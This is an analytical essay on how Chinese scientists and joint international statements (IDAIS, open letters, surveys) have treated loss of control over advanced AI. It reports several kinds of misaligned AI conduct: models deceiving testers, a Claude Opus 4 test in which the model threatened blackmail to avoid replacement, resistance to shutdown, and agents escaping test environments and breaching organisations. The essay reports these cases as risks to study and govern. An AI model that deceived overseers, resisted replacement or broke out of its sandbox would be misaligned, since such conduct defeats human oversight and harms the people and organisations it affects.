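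Once strong AI is in use, its designers must also make sure that it has no motive to harm people. The article takes four methods for this from Bostrom and finds difficulties in several. Engineers could write rules or goals directly, but a machine told to keep people smiling might do so by stimulating their facial muscles. They could train the system to limit its own ambitions. They could make a system with good motives more intelligent, though the motives might not survive the change. Or they could give the machine a procedure for working out the right standards itself.

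The article's weakest part is its final recommendation, to give AGI human values. The authors first suggest that a program could generate rules at random and keep the ones that score best. They then say that human values are the product of a long evolution and would be extremely difficult to reproduce, except perhaps by simulating a whole brain. Logogram considers this a string of related thoughts more than a serious research plan, and notes that the authors use "consciousness" both for something they want to build and for the thing they fear.

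The paper nevertheless concludes that if AI undergoes an intelligence explosion, the default result is certain catastrophe. It calls for a controlled explosion, more international cooperation and more Chinese specialists, but not for a halt to AI development.

### Does greater intelligence rule out control?

Zhou, Zhao and the 2021 article all give a machine's superior intelligence as a reason to doubt that people could control it. The conclusion does not strictly follow, since even a child can switch off a chess program that outplays every human. To escape control, a system would also need a goal that conflicts with what people want, skills that help it resist them, such as persuasion or hacking, and an opportunity to use those skills.

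People can also lose control of machines that are no more intelligent than they are. According to Logogram, Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the robots were still rudimentary. In David Krueger's example, the agent that deleted emails was no cleverer than its owner.

The Chinese arguments mostly relied on the assumption that strong AI would be conscious and therefore have a will of its own, and critics attacked that assumption. In July 2017 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience in Beijing that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu Hai replied in Wenhui Bao (2017) that the prediction made sense only if machines were conscious, which Harari himself said they were not. Yu argued that a machine might learn what people like, but not why they love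 *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Liu Feng, who studies the internet as a brain-like system, told a panel recorded by SELF (2018), a Chinese science lecture series, that science had no path to machine consciousness. He compared some of the fears about AI to those of the man in a Chinese fable who worried that the sky would fall.

This reply answers the worry about a machine that rebels because it has become self-aware, but not the worry about one that pursues a badly written goal, like the machine that stimulates people's faces to make them smile. Such a machine would have the reason to resist shutdown that Krueger described even if it had no feelings or sense of self.

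A different reply had appeared in 2016 on the website of the People's Tribune, a party magazine. *How “Strong AI” Will Change the World* argued that people build machines to surpass human abilities in some respect, and that losing control of one is the same kind of event as losing control of an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant. The comparison is reasonable for a system that breaks down, since engineers can study a crash and fix the next aircraft. But a system that understood its tests, unlike a dam, might behave safely during them in order to cause harm later. The essay also limited its claim to the machines of its day, including AlphaGo, which did not worry Zhou either.

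Two other replies focused on people. Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, accepted that superintelligence might dominate or even destroy humanity, but pointed out that people keep raising their own intellectual powers as they improve their machines. This helps only if people improve fast enough, and engineers can copy and upgrade software much faster than people can change their brains. Yuan Wei (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, took the Marxist view that AI's benefits and risks come from how people use it, which the economic system determines. That may explain why a company under competitive pressure would release a dangerous system, but it gives no reason to think that a socialist laboratory could control a system that a capitalist one could not.

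These replies do not refute a weaker version of the argument, which is that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for people to confirm that they control it, because they understand less of what it does and can trust tests of it less. Zhou's advice then depends on whether the possible harm is so great that people should give up the benefits when they cannot be sure of control. Huang had reason to answer differently, because he hoped that a superbrain would carry humanity beyond its physical limits.

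### Fu Ying and the first talks on military AI

The first Chinese writing on AI and arms control was about weapons in war, with little on superintelligence. In April 2018, Chinese diplomats at a UN meeting in Geneva said that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition covered only weapons that met several criteria, including being impossible to stop once started and killing indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

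In an early 2019 essay on AI and international relations, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued that AI could shift the balance of power between states and change how they fight, and that governments should agree on common norms while the technology was still young. She drew on six principles that Tsinghua scholars had presented in 2018: well-being, security, sharing, peace, the rule of law and cooperation. These principles were aims for a negotiation and, unlike the missile treaties, contained no numerical limits or inspection rules.

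In October 2019 Fu's centre at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Her American counterpart was John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. In a joint article in the magazine *Noema* in December 2020, the two urged their governments to discuss which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how people should supervise such weapons. Both ideas restrict how armed forces behave, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement did, but neither would stop a laboratory from building a more powerful model. The dialogue has continued through several low points in US-China relations, and its participants were still making proposals in 2026.

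### How little there was to read

The main Chinese texts on uncontrollable AI were few and mostly short. Zhou's essay and Huang's reply are two pages each, and the 2021 article is seven. Gao, Huang and colleagues wrote that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI, paid little attention to AGI safety and lagged behind foreign research on it.

Few researchers at Chinese institutions also took part in foreign initiatives on AI risks. Of more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, only one worked at a Chinese institution, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Life Institute funded 37 researchers to work on AI safety, none of them at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions, all in Hong Kong.

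These figures measure how many Chinese researchers took part in Western projects, so they miss debate in Chinese. In November 2017, for example, researchers at the internet company Tencent and a government think tank published a book that discussed the principles agreed at Asilomar in detail and called for strong regulation and "controlling spells" for AI. Ding presented Zhao's essay as proof that China was discussing AI ethics, contrary to what foreigners assumed.

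Many Chinese scientists also thought there was plenty of time. Zhang Bo wrote in 2018 that real AI was still far off, and the mathematician Xu Zongben said in 2020 that autonomous intelligence would take decades more work. Huang's forecasts pointed to about 2045.

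## 2023 to 2026: the joint statements Chinese scientists have signed

After the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, forecasts that strong AI was decades away began to look less plausible. Between March 2023 and April 2026, researchers working in China signed at least ten joint texts with foreign colleagues about the dangers of advanced AI. The first was a call for a six-month pause, and the latest sets out a plan to counter hackers and bioterrorists who use AI.

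### Two open letters and a speech at the United Nations

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no leading laboratory paused. Zeng Yi signed the letter, according to MIRI.

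David Krueger, who later spoke alongside Zeng and Xue Lan on Sanders's panel, suggested following it with a single sentence that people could sign even if they disagreed about everything else. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng. The sentence committed them to very little, since a signatory could still think that nobody should build superintelligence or that a careful company should build it first.

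Zeng gave his reasons on 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. He said that in the short term people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and that in the long term nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades. In a March 2024 interview, which MIRI also quotes, he said such a system would see people the way people see ants.

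In Zeng's comparison, a machine could endanger people without being hostile, just as people build roads over ants without hating them. The machine would still need some reason to get in people's way, and in the interview Zeng mentioned the common view that a superintelligence would compete with people for resources. Zhao Tingyang had the same worry in 2018, when he made almost unlimited energy his first condition for safety.

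China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the same Security Council meeting that humanity must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. Zeng's warning about control was therefore close to his government's position, though he went further by talking about extinction.

### Oxford, October 2023: registration and shutdown

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and released its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text in English and Chinese.

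Unlike the one-sentence statement, this text recommended specific policies. The signatories asked governments to require developers to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI accidents and have independent auditors examine developers. They asked AI companies to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

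They also proposed red lines, which the statement did not specify. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies. The signatories asked governments to work together to create and maintain the capacity to do this, but no government can reach every copy of an open-source model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

The Chinese text is slightly stronger than the English one. In English, the signatories believe AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in Chinese they believe it will (*jiang*). In the English text, developers "should" satisfy regulators that a system will not cross the red lines, while in the Chinese text they must prove it to get the regulators' approval. If the Chinese signatories had wanted to impress foreigners while reassuring people at home, one would expect the English text to be the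 stronger one.

### Beijing, March 2024: five red lines

The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at a hotel beside the Summer Palace in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) specified the lines that the Oxford statement had left open:

- **Replication and improvement.** A system must not have the ability to copy or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help. This covers building a new system that is as capable or more so.
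- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
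- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The last line protects the other four, because regulators would look for those dangers mainly by testing, and a system that could fool its testers would pass. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues had described this problem in 2021, warning that a system might obey only while it was weak.

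Three of the lines, on replication, cyberattacks and deception, forbid an ability as well as an act. A model that could break into a bank's software would cross the line even if it had never tried. This suits regulators, who can test for an ability before a model goes on sale. But the same ability lets a model find flaws in the software so that the bank can repair them, and companies want to sell models that do this well.

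The statement contains no numbers to settle such cases. The negotiators of SALT I could count missile launchers, but "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are open to dispute. Because of this, the signatories asked researchers to turn the lines into measurable tests before any system came close to crossing them, and they put the burden of proof on developers.

The statement also compares AI with nuclear weapons. Its signatories argue that international coordination by scientists and governments helped avert a thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and that humanity must coordinate again. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences and credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the NPT and the ABM Treaty. But governments often took years to accept the Pugwash scientists' proposals.

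Enforcement would also differ from that of Cold War treaties. SALT I and the INF Treaty limited the weapons of the states that signed them, but the Beijing signatories mainly want states to regulate developers at home. Each government would register models and training runs above a threshold of compute (computing power) or capability, and adopt rules that match a global standard. An international audit would judge those rules, and a country that failed it would lose access to global markets. This resembles aviation safety regulation more than missile control. It could work well against a company with foreign customers but badly against a military laboratory, because the laboratory has no foreign customers to lose.

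On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' announcement, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers had an interest in reporting a success and did not name the officials.

Thirteen of the 24 signatories worked in China, up from four at Oxford. Fu Ying and Xue signed for the first time. So did people who build and sell AI, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Huang Tiejun also signed, six years after telling Zhou Zhihua that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence. Signing was consistent with that view, because the red lines would constrain strong AI without forbidding it.

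### Venice, September 2024: safety cases and verification

Two months after the Beijing meeting, 25 experts published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. Four of them worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. The experts proposed rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Governments could agree on such rules without first agreeing on a forecast of AI progress. Russell said in a University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, that the article called for strict government regulation in place of voluntary codes written by industry.

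The third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, developed this idea into a procedure, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls a safety assurance framework. States would first set early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model might be close to a red line. For example, one threshold might be the ability to guide a biology student through most of the steps for growing a dangerous virus. A model below that threshold would need only limited testing.

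The developer of a model above the threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community the design is safe. Builders of nuclear power stations already have to do this. For the virus example, the developer might have to show how often its safeguards fail when skilled people try to get round them, and why that rate is low enough. Independent auditors with access to the company's staff, systems and records would check the argument, and the state could require experts to approve it before any further training or release. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model, and automatic checks would shut it down if someone used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

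In the same statement, however, the signatories say that the science needed to control such systems does not yet exist. If that is right, no developer could honestly write a convincing safety case for a very capable model, and a state that enforced the rule strictly would in effect halt work above the threshold until that science existed. The signatories do not draw this conclusion, and a government could avoid a halt by accepting weaker safety cases.

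The other new element was verification: the signatories want research into techniques that let one state check another's claims about AI safety. For example, a government might declare the size of its largest training run, and a rival would want to confirm this without seeing the model. The statement lists independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible methods, but does not work out any of them. A group of international funds would pay for the research. In the text that Gardels reproduces, these funds should eventually amount to a third of spending on AI research and development, but the version in the statement archive has only "a significant fraction".

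Third, they proposed an international body to bring national safety authorities together. It would make sure that states register models, report incidents, and agree in advance on tripwires and emergency plans. The signatories also asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over capabilities, which could also appeal to Chinese readers.

Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the Venice statement was relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. That is fair if the statement is read on its own, because it mentions loss of control and malicious use in a single sentence. But its signatories relied on the Beijing red lines to define the dangers and focused on what to do about them.

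### 2025: models that deceive, and two public appeals

According to MIRI, Yao warned in June 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks". A month later he attended the fourth IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, hosted it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean.

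The meeting was about deception. The signatories went further than Yao had in June, saying that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control. Evidence of this kind had been accumulating. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 read in a fictional company's emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The scenario was artificial and left the model few other options, so the result does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But it gave laboratories a way to study the treacherous turn, which had been a thought experiment in the 2021 Chinese article.

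According to IDAIS, the Shanghai signatories asked developers to test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. They asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, so that nobody has to add safeguards later. They also asked states to agree on globally verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate the checks. The important addition to the Beijing proposal was that the red lines should be verifiable. The scientists again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

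The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Its signatories ask governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign left the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats. It offers examples, including a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but does not endorse any of them. Leaving the choice open helped the campaign attract more than 300 prominent supporters, but governments still have to do the hardest part of the work, which is agreeing on specific lines.

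Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue all signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as did Huang and Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu. For the first time, several Chinese institutions also signed in their own names: Zhipu (under its new name, Z.ai), Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which had published the Beijing AI Principles in 2019.

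A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the most demanding of the ten statements. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that supporters ranged from Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, to Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

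This was close to what Zhou had advised in 2018, except that a prohibition would bind everyone, including researchers who disagreed. It would also end if its two conditions were met. The statement is clear as a demand on governments, but it has no threshold for when a model counts as superintelligent and no method for detecting whether a country is secretly building one. Negotiators would have to write nearly all of the agreement.

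### London, April 2026: a warning with a date

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, ten days before the Senate panel. Its signatories warned that, on current trends, individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Their examples of attacks that once needed ample resources include shutting down a hospital, a water supply, a power grid or air traffic control. Tsinghua University's *Preventing Large-Scale Harm to Society from AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) carries the full statement.

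The signatories point out that the best AI systems can already finish in hours coding work that would take a team of experts weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Someone who lacks these skills now needs only access to such a system. The signatories think some damage is now likely, but that quick action can still keep it from spreading through society.

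The London forecast falls due in April 2027. By late August 2026, AI models had escaped their test environments and breached several organisations, according to Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter that month predicting far more widespread attacks "in the coming months". The companies wanted more money spent on cyberdefence, which some of them sell. The breaches are strong evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence for the forecast, which is about whether people with few resources will get hold of such models.

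Much of the statement is a list of recommended measures. Governments and developers should agree on the levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, and should put these requirements in a legal compact rather than rely on promises. Developers should let trusted defenders use new models first so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. The leading AI countries, especially the United States and China, should share information about attacks.

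The signatories expect misuse in biology to follow more slowly. They report that in two years the leading systems went from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. By mid-2025 these systems could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, which is far short of making a weapon. Among other measures, the signatories propose requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen orders, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus from them.

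Some of these measures would be a particular burden for Chinese developers, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The signatories note that an open-weight release cannot be undone and that safeguards on these models are fragile. They therefore want developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data and to delay the release of models that are too good at hacking.

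The London statement completes a shift, begun in Shanghai, from distant risks to nearer ones. In 2023 the Oxford signatories wrote of an existential risk in the coming decades. In 2025 the Shanghai signatories described how existing models behaved, and in 2026 the London signatories gave a one-year forecast about a particular kind of attacker. The London statement doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction", and it mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the risks ahead. The nuclear comparison has also changed. The Beijing signatories pointed to the avoidance of a thermonuclear war, while the London signatories cite Chernobyl, an accident that turned the public against a useful industry.

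Progress in AI explains part of this, since hacking by AI was a distant prospect in 2023 but urgent by 2026. The narrower subject is also easier for rival governments to agree on, because Washington and Beijing both want to keep AI hacking tools from criminals and neither has to give up a weapon to do so. But both could carry out every measure in the London statement and still race each other to superintelligence.

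The English text puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the official Chinese translation puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. None of these figures seems to come from a calculation.

### Twenty-five people, 44 signatures

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, so those in China can be counted. The table includes Zhang Ya-Qin for the Venice statement, although that list omits him and another IDAIS list includes him.

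| Meeting | Signatories based in China | First-time signatories among them |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 | 9 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 12 | 4 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 | 8 |

The 44 signatures come from 25 people. Eleven of them signed more than once and account for 30 of the 44. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all of the first four statements, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists both as signatories of the fifth. Zeng, Xue, Fu Ying and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, each signed three of the first four.

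The other texts add few prominent names. All four Chinese researchers who co-wrote the *Science* article are among the 25, as are Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng, who signed the open letters. The September 2025 call adds two more Tsinghua academics, Zhan Xianyuan and Liang Zheng, and some less well-known people, such as a professor at Guangzhou University and the founder of a Beijing law firm.

Seven of the 25 are at Tsinghua. Five others are business people, and most of the rest work at BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or other universities. Younger technical researchers joined at the Shanghai meeting, as did Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that helps to write China's AI standards. Hu is also named in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a joint document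 from July of that year.

A signature is good evidence that someone will stand behind a claim in public. Signing in October 2023 was significant for people who could lose their posts, since Xi did not speak of loss of control until almost three years later. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed repeatedly, so it is unlikely that either did so on a whim. But 25 names are too few to show what thousands of other Chinese AI researchers think.

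It is harder to infer each signatory's detailed views. A group that drafts a text in two or three days has to compromise, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may sign because the proposed audits seem sensible. A missing name is even less informative. Zeng is not on the Shanghai list, but he signed the call for red lines two months later. The organisers also decide whom to invite, so most researchers never had the chance to sign or refuse.

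A signature also does not commit the signer's employer. Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed a call for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, but it gave nobody the power to check whether Zhipu or ByteDance did so. Wei and Hu work for an institute that reports to a ministry. Their signatures suggest that the ministry did not object to the subject, but did not commit the Chinese government to any red line.

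## How widely Chinese researchers share the concern

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of AI researchers in China. The IDAIS organisers chose whom to invite, so their 25 Chinese signatories are not a representative sample of the profession. The nearest evidence comes from three surveys in China, two of mixed groups and one of students, and from international surveys in which people who work or studied in China are a minority. All of this polling took place before 2025, so it cannot show whether views changed after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 or after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

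### Surveys in China, 2021 to 2024

Zeng Yi has asked about extinction most directly. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, report a survey that ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. They defined strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses people in every respect, and asked whether it "poses existential risks" to humans. Of the 1,032 respondents, 68.41 percent thought it did.

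Only 29 percent of these respondents were AI scholars or worked in AI research and development, and people in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk. Zeng's team spread the questionnaire partly through its own contacts on WeChat, which probably favoured people already interested in the subject. The team also reached 63 holders of academic honours through four professional bodies. In this group, 72.13 percent (44 of 61 answers) saw an existential risk, but the group is too small for the difference from the overall figure to mean much.

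Even so, 77.13 percent of respondents said that people should develop strong AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent must have held both views, since the two shares add up to more than 145 percent. A person could hold both if they thought the benefits were worth the risk, or expected scientists to solve the problem of control in time. There seemed to be plenty of time, since more respondents chose 2050 than any other date for the arrival of strong AI.

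In the spring of 2023, Zeng's team asked people about the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had just proposed. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the answers of 566 people up to 4 April. Of these, 27.39 percent supported a pause for systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 5.65 percent wanted to pause work on all large models. Another 30.57 percent opposed a pause, and 29.51 percent thought it would not work. Zeng had signed the institute's letter calling for the pause, so if his contacts leaned either way, they probably leaned towards a pause.

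Among respondents who worked on large models, 45.71 percent opposed the pause, but 81.43 percent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. The framework was easier to support because the question left its requirements undefined.

Students at China's two leading universities were much less worried. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University from 18 to 20 April 2024. Only 17.32 percent were worried that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", while 63.71 percent were not worried. The students ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics among the most likely causes of human extinction. But when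 they ranked only the dangers of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

The 68 percent from 2021 and the 17 percent from 2024 measure different things. Zeng and Sun asked people to suppose that strong AI exists, whereas only half of the students thought AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. A person can also recognise a risk without worrying about it. The students did want governments to act. Among them, 85.3 percent supported regulation of AI by the Chinese government, and 60.7 percent rejected the claim that AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. But only 35.16 percent supported a six-month pause, and 43.29 percent opposed it.

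The Chinese public has been more optimistic about AI than the American public. Corvino and Li cite a January 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans said that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The poll came ten months before ChatGPT's release, and a question about overall benefits does not measure how many people fear a catastrophe.

### Chinese researchers in international surveys

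AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5 percent among those who took it in North America or Europe.

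This is weak evidence about China. The Asian group includes graduates of Indian, Japanese and Korean universities, and some of its members now work in the West. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 percent. In the same survey, respondents judged the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5 percent in all regions. The median for an extremely good outcome was 15 percent in the Asian group and 10 percent elsewhere.

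The 2016 round has a figure for China itself, but it concerns timing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median forecast for human-level AI of 28 years among respondents with a first degree from China and 76 years among those with one from the United States. Zeng and Sun instead concluded from their own survey that Chinese scholars expect strong AI somewhat later than foreigners do. But they compared the share of their respondents who chose any date, including "after 2120", with foreign forecasts of a particular year.

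AI Impacts ran the newest round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The worldwide median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment had risen to 10 percent, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). This was the same as the Asian group's median a year earlier.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking AI researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how much their concerns differ. In June and July 2024 they instead asked 4,260 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Existential risk was named by 3 percent and alignment or control by 4 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use and 7.1 percent for the effect on jobs. About 300 respondents worked in China,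 and the questionnaire was available only in English.

The two results do not conflict, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. On this evidence, a Chinese AI researcher who considers extinction possible is not unusual, but nobody knows what percentage of the profession agrees or how opinion has changed since 2024.

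### Chinese papers and official documents

Chinese media reports and party documents could show changes that the surveys missed. Singer and colleagues drew on hundreds of them, along with dozens of interviews. They describe a concern that began with a small group of scientists and became respectable once prominent Chinese figures took part in foreign summits and statements. They did not count how often the documents mention AGI or loss of control, so their work is better evidence of how the concern spread than of how widely it spread.

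A reader's comment under Logogram's essay gives a rough indication from research papers. The reader searched the Map of Science, a Georgetown University centre's database that groups papers by topic, and found only eight groups of AI safety papers with a Chinese share above 10 percent. The topics the reader listed were mainly protection against manipulated inputs and hidden back doors, ways to explain a model's decisions, and safe methods of training by trial and error. All of these would help people keep control of a powerful system, but a researcher can work on them without believing that such a system might escape. The search was informal, and its result depends on how the database classifies papers.

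### The sceptics and the replies to them

Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks language models are the wrong approach to AGI. In *Brain in a Vat* (2023), he and two colleagues argued that common tests overstate what these models can do. In their view, a generally intelligent agent sets itself new tasks, acts on its own values and learns about the world by acting in it, which a system trained only on text cannot do. Some respondents to the 2023 pause survey agreed that large models would not lead to real intelligence, and did not want state investment to favour them.

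Zhu and his colleagues judged the models of 2023, which were much weaker than those of 2026. Even if they are right, AGI would only take longer or need a different design. It would be no safer, because a machine that sets its own tasks according to its own values is close to what Zhou Zhihua warned against in 2018.

Today's agents can also escape control without being AGI. In *Foreign Policy* in August 2026, Xiao Qian pointed to an OpenAI agent that reportedly got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao thinks the incident shows how capable agents have become and why countries need to cooperate when one fails.

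Other scientists give priority to more ordinary harms. Even before ChatGPT was released, Zhang Bo called the flaws of AI "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern". According to Logogram, in 2022 he already considered fraud with deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) a significant danger, but dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. But he has also said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them.

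Huang Tiejun argues that a government should prepare for both sudden and slow dangers. He says that sudden ones, such as the first atomic bomb, alarm everyone at once, while slow ones, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser, are hard to measure and easy to neglect. He counts the mass of poor text that language models produce as a slow danger. When respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey described the risks of strong AI in their own words, they mentioned loss of control most often, and many also mentioned unemployment.

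A more political objection is that talk of extinction serves American interests. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the centre whose founding director was Fu Ying, argues that a nuclear weapon's blast, radiation and fallout are measurable, but nobody can prove which danger from AI is the greatest, so each power can promote the danger that suits it. On this view, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies look like indispensable partners in controlling the danger. Corvino and Li mention a related suspicion, that Western "doomerism" is an attempt to hold back technology in developing countries.

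The essay identifies a real difficulty for a treaty, because states that disagree about the danger will also disagree about what to limit. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and Zhou Zhihua and Zhao Tingyang were writing about uncontrollable AI in Chinese five years before the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction.

In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), the philosopher Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong argues that both countries have a strong interest in preventing a catastrophe from misaligned AI, however intense their rivalry. He proposes that they assess the risks jointly, act together against malicious users and expand academic collaboration, none of which would require China to let the US government decide what Chinese laboratories build.

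Wong's point also answers the fear that falling behind is the greater danger, which is a strong concern for a government that has refused to slow down. A country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it cannot control. This argument is weaker for less powerful systems, which a rival could control and use to its advantage.

Huang opposes slowing down for a different reason. He signed the 2023 pause letter, according to Logogram, but in a 2025 interview he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. This argument works only if safety measures can keep up with AI's capabilities. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development, but doubts that this will happen. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has itself produced little safety research.

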